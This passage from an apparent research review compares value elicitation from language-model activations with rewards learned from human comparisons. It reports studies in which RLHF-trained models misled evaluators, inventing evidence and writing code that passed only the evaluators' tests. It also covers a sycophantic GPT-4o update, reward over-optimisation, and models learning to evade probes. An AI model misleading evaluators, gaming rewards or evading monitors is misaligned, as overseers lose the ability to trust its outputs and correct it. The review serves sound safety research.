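where Var is the variance of the scores. Suppose half the maths solutions score +2 and half −2, which gives a variance of 4. If every political claim scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the political claims split between +1 and −1 it is 80%, and if they split between +2 and −2, as the maths does, it is 50%.

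Every method that lacked labels for the task scored below 60%, including some that ranked right solutions above wrong ones with an AUC over 0.8. When the political and maths scores have the same average, a figure below 60% means that the political scores are spread at least four fifths as widely as the maths scores. A low figure can also mean that the averages differ, as with CCS, which had partly learned to tell maths from politics. That is a failure but not overconfidence. Bootstrapping is the clearest case of overconfidence. It did well on the maths, but Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

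The prompt may have encouraged this because it ended with "I think this claim is", which people usually follow with an opinion. A base model that completes it confidently may be predicting how people talk about politics. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on the resulting labels would score liberal answers above conservative ones.

Human comparisons at least preserve a record of disagreement, since the options get nearly equal scores when raters split evenly. A method that rewards coherence tends to settle an open question in favor of one side, because labels that split at random are unpredictable and incur a penalty of a full bit each, while labels that always side with one camp incur almost none.

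In an informal experiment, a reader who had been replicating ICM ran it on a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas and periodically asked the system to explain its labels. The reader described the results in a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement. The explanations settled on a contrast between restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. The reader compared this to PCA. A model's explanation of its own labels is weak evidence about how it produced them. If the explanations are accurate, the method found a real difference between moral choices, but not the difference between right and wrong ones.

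### Ensembles and easy examples

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least one had found the right concept. They used 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. In one version, they added these up one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the running total on more than half of the examples. This has the same weakness as a majority vote among raters, because probes that track the same distracting feature will outweigh the rest.

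The other remedy was to use the easy statements about numbers. In one version, the researchers trained a probe on the CCS loss and the labels for these statements together. In another, they weighted each probe in an ensemble by how well it did on the easy statements, so that a probe with an AUC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

Neither remedy worked reliably. PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments, while bootstrapping did the reverse. None of the combinations reached 60% relative confidence on the mixture of maths and politics. A normalisation method that other researchers designed to suppress distracting features did not appreciably help with the professor either.

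The researchers could tell which method had worked on which dataset only because they had the correct labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has such labels, a failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm. Developers can still test for a distraction without correct labels, but only if they already suspect it. For example, they can change the professor's stated answer, leave everything else alone, and see whether the method's label changes.

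### Whether a description or a few labels would be enough

Defenders of elicitation can reply that people can specify which concept they want. Wen and colleagues say that ICM gives limited control over a model's behaviour. They expect people to supply a task description or a written set of principles, and to check that the model interprets it as intended.

Descriptions have some effect, as the safety instruction in Lin and colleagues' prompt showed. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths improved the accuracy of unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA. But the effect was less consistent in other models, and the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the best wording.

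The LIAR and Civil Comments prompts also explicitly named the intended concept, but most methods still followed the competing one. A description may therefore be enough only when the concept it names is already the most salient. Larger models may follow descriptions better; the tests with competing features used an 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't rule this out.

There is better evidence that labels help, though most of it involves more than a few. Farquhar and colleagues' logistic regression, trained on a full set of labels for the task, worked well in all their experiments. In the test with political claims, a probe trained to score those claims at 0.5 did so, although it may only have learned to recognise politics. Shrivastava and colleagues found that 16 correct examples in the prompt brought accuracy on GSM8K to about 68%, compared with about 61% for the best result with random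 labels. But the dataset in that test had no strong competing feature, so the result shows how much labels help a model do the task, not whether a few of them can stop it from following such a feature.

In one check, Wen and colleagues started ICM on TruthfulQA with initial labels that were all wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately because the search corrected them. That is reassuring if the salient concept is the right one, but otherwise the search could overwrite a developer's few correct labels just as easily, unless the developer holds them fixed.

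A few labels are more obviously useful for detecting the wrong concept. The professor's opinion differs from the truth on half of the maths pairs, so ten carefully checked labels have a 99.9% chance of including a pair that distinguishes the two. Moral concepts overlap much more. If "wrong" and "widely condemned" agree in 95% of cases, a developer would need 59 randomly chosen labels for a 95% chance of including at least one case where they differ. Easy examples such as theft and murder don't help, since they are both wrong and widely condemned. The informative labels concern acts that are wrong but widely accepted, or right but widely condemned, and labellers are most likely to disagree about those acts.

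## How much of a reward model's values come from pretraining

To test whether comparisons teach a reward model its values or mostly adjust values it already encodes, researchers can train reward models from different starting models on the same comparisons. If the comparisons teach the values, the reward models should end up alike. If they mostly adjust existing values, the differences between the starting models should remain.

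*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that changing only the base model substantially changes a reward model's performance. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues asked whether the choice of base model also changes the reward model's values.

### Scoring every possible answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The researchers ask a reward model a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and try every token in the model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.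 This ranks every one-token answer, so the ranking doesn't depend on which words the researchers thought to try.

In the earlier study, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading open reward models, the choice of starting model explained 27% of the variation in how much their token rankings differed.

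The 2026 study extended the test beyond two words by using a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of value. Agency covers the pursuit of one's own goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion covers relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The researchers used the same ten reward models to score 263 words from the dictionary as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

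For the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the question about the worst thing. This reversal is hard to explain by reward models' tendency to overvalue common tokens, which the earlier study found, because that tendency alone would rank common words highly for both questions.

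The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the ranks in both groups followed a bell curve, a rank drawn from the higher group would be higher than one drawn from the lower group about 61% of the time. The preference is also only relative, because Llama-based models still put more communion words than agency words at the top. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

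The researchers repeated the test with words for moral foundations. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they are weak evidence of a difference in values and may reflect how highly a model scores those words as answers to either question.

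The ten models also differ in size, and their developers used different data and methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Attributing the difference to pretraining therefore requires evidence from the language models themselves.

### The reward implied by two language models

Suppose that somebody had produced Llama by training Gemma with RLHF. Nobody did, but one can work out what reward it would have taken. The formula for the best policy gives

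Llama(y|x) = Gemma(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

r(x, y) = β · log[Llama(y|x) / Gemma(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Any two models define such a reward, provided that the first gives some probability to every answer the second can give. (The formulas in the 2026 study use β in two different senses, but this changes only the scale of the reward.)

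With invented numbers, suppose Llama answers "Freedom" with probability 0.40 and Gemma with 0.05, while for "Love" the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60. With β = 1, the implied reward is log 8 = 2.08 for "Freedom" and log(1/6) = −1.79 for "Love", plus the shared constant. But a meaningless fragment with a probability of 10^−8 in Llama and 10^−12 in Gemma would score 9.2, far above "Freedom", though neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

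score = ½(p + q) · log(q/p)

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. The scores become 0.47 for "Freedom", −0.63 for "Love" and about 0.00000005 for the fragment.

The researchers checked the measure by fine-tuning a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". When they compared the copy with the original, all ten words ranked highest. They then compared the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The pairings reuse the same few models, so they provide much less evidence than 21 independent tests would.

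The rest of the ranking fits the pattern less clearly. The seven tokens that most favoured Llama included "Friend" and "Har", which could be the beginnings of the communion words "Friendship" and "Harmony". A single token may not show what a model would go on to write.

The implied reward depends only on the probability each model assigns to each answer. It puts language models and reward models on a comparable scale, but it can show that a language model "values" freedom only in the sense that the model is likely to say it. The models in these comparisons had also been post-trained, so the differences between them could come from their developers' earlier preference data. The best evidence that the differences begin in pretraining is a separate test on the base models of the same two sizes. Ranking 82 nouns by log-probability gave the same pattern. Agency nouns ranked higher in Llama and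 communion nouns ranked higher in Gemma, and both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

### Training on the same comparisons

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. The datasets were Skywork, which has about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

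With Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies. It levelled off about a third of the way through training, without closing. Training made two passes through the data, so at that point the models had not yet seen every comparison once. Over the full run, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered those for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model moved the other way, raising "families" and "marriages" and lowering "accuracy". The same comparisons pulled the two models towards each other, which would not have happened if comparisons only pointed each model to its existing values.

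| Reward models compared | Comparisons used in training | Difference in agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely overcome |
| Qwen and Llama | Up to 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, with a regulariser | Over 630,000 | Remains |

Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma at the start, and on Skywork its distance from the others seemed, if anything, to widen. The regularised models in the last row came from another group, whose method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text. It may also preserve the model's preferences among words, but nobody has trained an unregularised pair on the same data to test this.

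The threshold of about 100,000 comparisons would be hard for an academic project to reach, but not for a large company. Bai and colleagues' first batch of helpfulness data would fall short of it, while Meta collected 3 million judgments for Llama 2. The threshold is uncertain because it is based on only two dimensions of value and on models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computation, and updating the whole network might have erased more of the difference.

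One-word answers may also exaggerate how much reward models inherit. Token search tests the models on questions such as whether love is greater than freedom, but preference datasets mostly contain longer answers to practical requests, and few of those comparisons can bear on such questions. On ordinary pairs of answers, the Llama-based and Gemma-based models may agree much more, since both kinds rank near the top of the same benchmark. The earlier study found similar biases in longer answers, but it produced those answers by searching for high-scoring strings, so they were not what an assistant would write.

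*Value Drifts* (2025), which tracks the values language models express during post-training, reports that supervised fine-tuning on example answers sets most of these values, while common preference datasets hardly change them. The chosen and rejected answers in those datasets express similar values. When the researchers built synthetic pairs with a wider gap in values, preference training could override the values set earlier. Inherited values may therefore survive preference training because the comparisons rarely involve them, even if more relevant comparisons would change them.

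Some of a reward model's biases probably come from the comparisons. The earlier study by Christian and colleagues found that reward models gave low scores to answers naming groups such as Jews and Black people, and suggested that this may be an unintended effect of training for harmlessness. If raters often reject hateful answers, and hateful answers often name these groups, a reward model could learn to penalise the names.

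### Trade-offs in polite speech

Word rankings are weak evidence of how a model handles a conflict between values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied such a conflict in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, using a task from psychology. In the task, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The expert's true opinion is between one and five stars, and the language model chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

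A model of human politeness scores each possible remark with a weighted sum of three terms. The informational term is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating, the social term is the rating the listener will infer on average, and the third term covers how the speaker wants to come across. For an example with invented numbers and no third term, suppose a speaker could call a one-star cake "terrible" or "not amazing". "Terrible" leads the listener to infer one star with probability 0.8 and 1.3 stars on average, while the figures for "not amazing" are 0.3 and 2.2. With weights of 0.7 on the informational term and 0.3 on the social term, "terrible" scores higher, at 0.23 to −0.18. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, "not amazing" scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.69. A language model's weights can be estimated from the remarks it chooses.

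Murthy and colleagues tracked these weights as they further trained post-trained versions of Qwen (7 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion) on two preference datasets with two algorithms. In all eight combinations, the weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout. For both models, training on HH-RLHF led to a lower weight on information, and generally a higher weight on kindness, than training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-generated feedback. They conclude that the datasets shifted the course set by the starting model without making the two models converge.

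However, one measure did converge under PPO, one of the two algorithms. All four combinations of model and dataset ended at about 0.7 on the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project, where 1 means purely informational. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which had been trained on parts of both datasets, so this could show that a strong shared reward overrides the starting model. Murthy and colleagues started from post-trained models, so their results also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier post-training.

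### A shared concept with different weights

These experiments offer some support for elicitation. If a starting model's leanings are still visible after training on tens of thousands of comparisons, post-training does not easily replace the evaluations learned in pretraining. Yu and colleagues' finding that post-training mostly reorganises existing moral directions is consistent with this. Developers who collect comparisons already rely on the evaluations from pretraining without having examined them.

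But the inherited evaluations also differ between models. John Wentworth hoped that any system trained to predict human writing would arrive at much the same representation of human values. Llama and Gemma both learned from human writing, yet they differ on what the greatest thing ever is. A developer who elicited values from Llama would get a somewhat different result from one who used Gemma, and neither could claim to have found the single human answer.

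The disagreement is narrower than it may seem, because both kinds of reward model rank love and freedom among good things. People also disagree about which of the two matters more. The answers that one Gemma-based reward model scored lowest included "massacres" and "ransomware". Two models can share a concept of what is good and still weight its parts differently, as Qwen and Llama do with honesty and kindness. This fits Wentworth's own doubt about whether values are natural abstractions. Elicitation should then be more dependable for judging a cruel lie than for deciding how much kindness to give up for a frank answer.

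Preference comparisons do not remove the influence of pretraining, since two companies could buy identical labels and still end up with different reward models if they started from different base models. Either company could ask several base models for judgements and trust those judgements more where the models agree. Agreement would be imperfect evidence, though, because developers train on much of the same web text and their models may share its mistakes.

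### Shaping values through the training text

If pretraining leaves lasting values, developers can try to choose them by changing the text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this with 124-million-parameter models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. In one experiment, they used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. They trained the models on all the text, then prompted them with the "good" marker. The models' output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

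Introducing the markers later in training worked less well. In a similar experiment on leaking personal information, the score was 0.0013 when the markers were present throughout training, 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half, and 0.0023 when they appeared only in the last tenth. However, the "human preferences" in these experiments came from automatic tools that detect particular kinds of text. The experiments show that pretraining can teach a model to avoid insults, which is much easier than teaching it how to weigh values.

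Newer studies add pretraining text about how an AI system should behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. With these documents, the base model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, down from 45%. On scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained with the added documents. The tests offered only two options, so they measure a model's prediction of what an AI would do more than the model's own behaviour in a long task.

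Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They tested the 3-billion-parameter models on dilemmas such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. Models trained on the same reflections only in the final stage of pretraining ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without any. The benefit of the early reflections shrank when the post-training data did not match them.

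These two studies differ on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents in the last 1% of base-model training. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when documents were added throughout. Minder and colleagues also found that late reflections were enough to make models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers, but not to change their priorities among values. A model may be able to learn late in training what an AI is supposed to do in familiar scenarios, while its general priorities take longer to form. This is only a guess, since each group trained few models, all of them small.

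Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give the strongest reason to doubt that values from late pretraining will last. They trained a model of roughly 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

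Two differences might explain why 164 examples reversed one value but 77,000 comparisons did not erase another. The first is that the charter came late and concerned a fictional world, whereas Llama and Gemma absorbed their leanings throughout pretraining. The second is that each of the 164 examples directly opposed the charter, while hardly any ordinary comparisons set love against freedom. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding a few hundred comparisons between agency and communion to the Skywork data. If the gap between Llama and Gemma then closed, the lack of relevant comparisons would better explain why it had persisted.

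## What happens when each signal is used as a training target

A developer can learn a reward from human comparisons or read one from a model's activations, then train a policy to score highly on it. Most tests of the two signals only measure how well they rank existing answers. Training is a more demanding test because it pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, including answers unlike any that researchers used to check the signal.

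Suppose a signal's score for an answer is

0.9 × quality + 0.44 × length

where quality and length vary independently and by similar amounts in ordinary answers. This signal picks the better of two ordinary answers about 86% of the time. Now suppose that a policy can lengthen its answers at a tenth of the KL cost of improving them by the same amount, and that these costs grow with the square of the change. The policy that gets the most score for its KL then raises length about five times as much as quality, and about 70% of its higher score comes from length. If answers get worse beyond a certain length, more training will eventually lower their quality while the score continues to rise. The same would be true if the score came from a probe.

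### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much to consult at every stage. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, on those labels, optimised policies against these models, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

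They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

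where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2 and is back to zero at d = 4. Picking the best of n answers has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 150 answers and the return to zero at about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

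The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so its labels contained no random mistakes. Over-optimisation therefore does not depend on careless raters. Simple noise in the reward model cannot fully explain it either. Suppose the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, with the gold score accounting for 80% of the variance. Answers with a reward score 10 points above the mean would then have gold scores averaging 8 points above it, and those 20 points above would average 16. The gap would grow, but the average gold score would keep rising. It can fall only if high-scoring answers differ from ordinary ones in some way that the reward model scores incorrectly.

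Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. The KL penalty, which is part of the standard objective, acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve used for reinforcement learning fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

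Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much more data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained on its preferences were built on Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

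where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. The formula resembles the one for picking the best of many random draws, where each further improvement requires many more draws. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.83 to 3.55, a gain of about 25% for a hundred times the data. The KL limit should also grow only with log M, so a company that buys far more comparisons can safely optimise only slightly harder.

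The proof behind this formula assumes that the learner gets all its information about answer quality from the comparisons. That assumption would be false if pretraining had already taught the reward model what a good answer is. But these reward models were pretrained and the formula still fitted closely, so pretraining may increase the gain from a given number of comparisons without changing how slowly the gain grows as more are added.

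All these studies use another model in place of the people whose approval the reward model is meant to predict. They show policies exploiting differences between a reward model and the judge it is trained to predict. Fresh comparisons can reduce those differences, as Bai and colleagues found with their weekly updates. The studies don't show whether the judge approves of the right things.

### Effects on trustworthiness, by area

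Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested this more directly in *More RLHF, More Trust?* by measuring qualities that the raters had not been asked to score individually. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it on the comparisons, once with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and once with DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

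| Area | What the test counted | Average change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Failures to recognise 983 wrong acts as wrong | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | No clear change |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Rose by 150% |
| Truthfulness | Correct choices on 817 TruthfulQA questions | Fell by 25% |
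| Privacy | Disclosure of details the user had asked it to protect | Rose by 12% |

The gain in machine ethics is the one clear success, and one would hope for it from harmlessness data, but it may not reflect better moral judgment. Every act in the test was wrong, and the models had to say whether it was against human morality, so a model that had simply become readier to say yes would also have improved. The stereotype result makes this a real possibility, because that score was the share of biased statements to which the model said yes. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users. Adding acceptable acts to the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at telling right from wrong.

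Most of the harm to truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping came from the first stage, when the models only imitated chosen answers, rather than from reward maximisation. Most of the harm to privacy came from the second stage, which used comparisons between chosen and rejected answers. Toxicity rose in the first stage because the models imitated toxic text in the chosen answers, then fell in the second because the rejected answers contained more of it. The study is therefore better evidence that general preference data omit or conflict with some values than that optimisation corrupts a good signal. Its models are also small and old by current standards.

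### More convincing without being more correct

A policy can also exploit the raters themselves. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used tasks with known answers to compare how often a model was correct with how often human evaluators judged it correct. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

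The researchers trained the question-answering model against two different rewards. One was learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because they had seen that evaluators mostly tried a few simple cases.

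| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering models selected or invented favourable evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. The models learned these behaviours without anyone asking for them or deliberately rewarding them.

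Asking these evaluators again would have made matters worse, because they approved of more wrong answers than before, and with the task-specific reward they did worse than a coin toss. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, asking the judge again would have exposed the problem, because the judge eventually rated the policy's output poorly. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, and the long passages and short deadlines made these tasks harder than many that raters face. But raters also work under time pressure, and many moral questions have no answer key that would reveal the mistake.

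The study also gives reason for caution about the elicitation route. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a probing method that detects, almost perfectly, when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code is doing so. It did no better than chance on errors that had emerged from ordinary RLHF. A probe that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that training produces unintentionally.

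### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A commercial product showed a similar gap between approval and quality in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

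The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

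Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

This account is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the company changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Still, it shows that a company can optimise for approval, test for approval, and miss a fault that its own written principles explicitly discourage. The testers who noticed something wrong judged the model by those principles and by how it felt in conversation, not by counting votes. The account doesn't show that learned rewards always lead to flattery, since another reward signal had apparently been limiting it.

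### Probes and internal features as rewards

Rewarding a concept that the model learned in pretraining can run into the same problems, because the probe used to measure the concept is also a proxy. Anything that moves the activations along the probe's direction raises the score. If researchers fit an honesty probe to blunt admissions and smoothly written lies, a policy could raise its score just by being blunt. If the probe reads the network being trained, training may also shift the activations along that direction without changing the text much. Models can learn to evade a probe when developers train against it.

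In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this while using probes to reduce factual errors in Gemma 3, a post-trained 12-billion-parameter model. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in Gemma's answers by searching the web, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the verdicts. One pair of probes found claims that were likely to be false. The model being trained then had to maintain, retract or correct each one, and another pair scored its retractions and corrections.

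The researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma so that the policy could not change the activations the probes read. They also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so that a strange text with a high probe score would still receive a low reward.

With the full system running, false claims fell by 58%. Most of that came from catching and correcting claims as the model wrote. Without monitoring, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims than the original and about as many claims overall, so it had not just become vaguer. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections made around 31% fewer false claims, which suggests that much of the benefit came from using the probes as detectors. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web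 search.

The researchers sampled 256 possible corrections for each error and chose among them either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade them from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently held information about which corrections were good that its grades did not reflect. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so this was not unsupervised elicitation.

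The result is the best evidence here that developers can train against a probe and get the behaviour they wanted, but Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the outcome, although people audited a sample. The policy also trained for only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation might still teach it to exploit the probes. A curve like Gao's, plotting independently checked accuracy against the probe's score, would show how far the training could safely go. False claims are also much easier to check than moral ones, and no one seems to have published an equivalent experiment with a probe for moral wrongness.

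Freezing the copy also has a drawback. A frozen model receives only the text, so its activations are the same whether the policy wrote "you were right to leave" out of concern for the facts or to please the user. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of rewarding text, because different internal processes can produce the same words and so receive the same reward. It proposes a small reward model, with about 46 million parameters, that scores reasoning by the attention patterns behind it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other methods that draw rewards from a model's internal signals. Such methods can in principle reward the right reasons, but if they read the policy's own internals, they lose the protection of freezing.

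The closest precedent for a moral signal is an older paper, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which introduced 25 text adventure games annotated to mark which actions were morally good or bad. It used a language model's moral judgements to steer an agent during play, and the agent behaved more morally without doing worse at the games. The annotations measured success independently of the language model's judgements, which a test of over-optimisation requires. But a chatbot can write anything, while a text adventure responds to a limited range of commands, so the agent had far less room to find an action that merely sounded harmless.

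### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Some researchers think neither route addresses the hardest part of the problem. In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, summed up their view in the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering people who thought that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what we meant by our instructions, and would therefore do it.

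Bensinger agreed that such a machine would understand. But its programmers have to give it an objective while it is still too simple to understand them, and it will act on that objective as it grows. It may later learn exactly what they wanted and see that their objective was a poor version of it. Learning this would not make it change course unless the original objective already gave weight to what they had meant. The programmers also can't ask the finished machine how they should have built it, because by then it already has its objective.

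Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that language models had changed part of this problem. Barnett accepted that MIRI's researchers had never expected an advanced AI to be ignorant of human values, and that GPT-4's good answers do not prove that it cares about them. But he identified a separate problem, which is obtaining an explicit function that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A system that understands values might not provide this, because it could lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 does answer when asked, and Barnett judged its answers to be about as sensible as an average person's. It also usually does what people intend rather than what they literally say. He concluded that MIRI had thought this function would be hard to specify and should now be more optimistic.

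Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting something into a system's preferences, as opposed to its picture of the world. The complexity of human values makes that step more delicate because more has to be transferred correctly.

Other readers argued about whether GPT-4 makes the transfer easier. One reconstruction of Barnett's case was that a program no longer has to spell out human values, because it can include a short instruction to ask GPT what is good. A critic answered that an instruction to call a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would be just as short, and nobody regards that as progress on alignment. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could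 be part of the system and share the system's understanding of what it is about to do. This is a fair answer to the practical objection, but a system with good advice available still needs a reason to follow it. Byrnes's plan is an attempt to supply one by making the system value "human flourishing".

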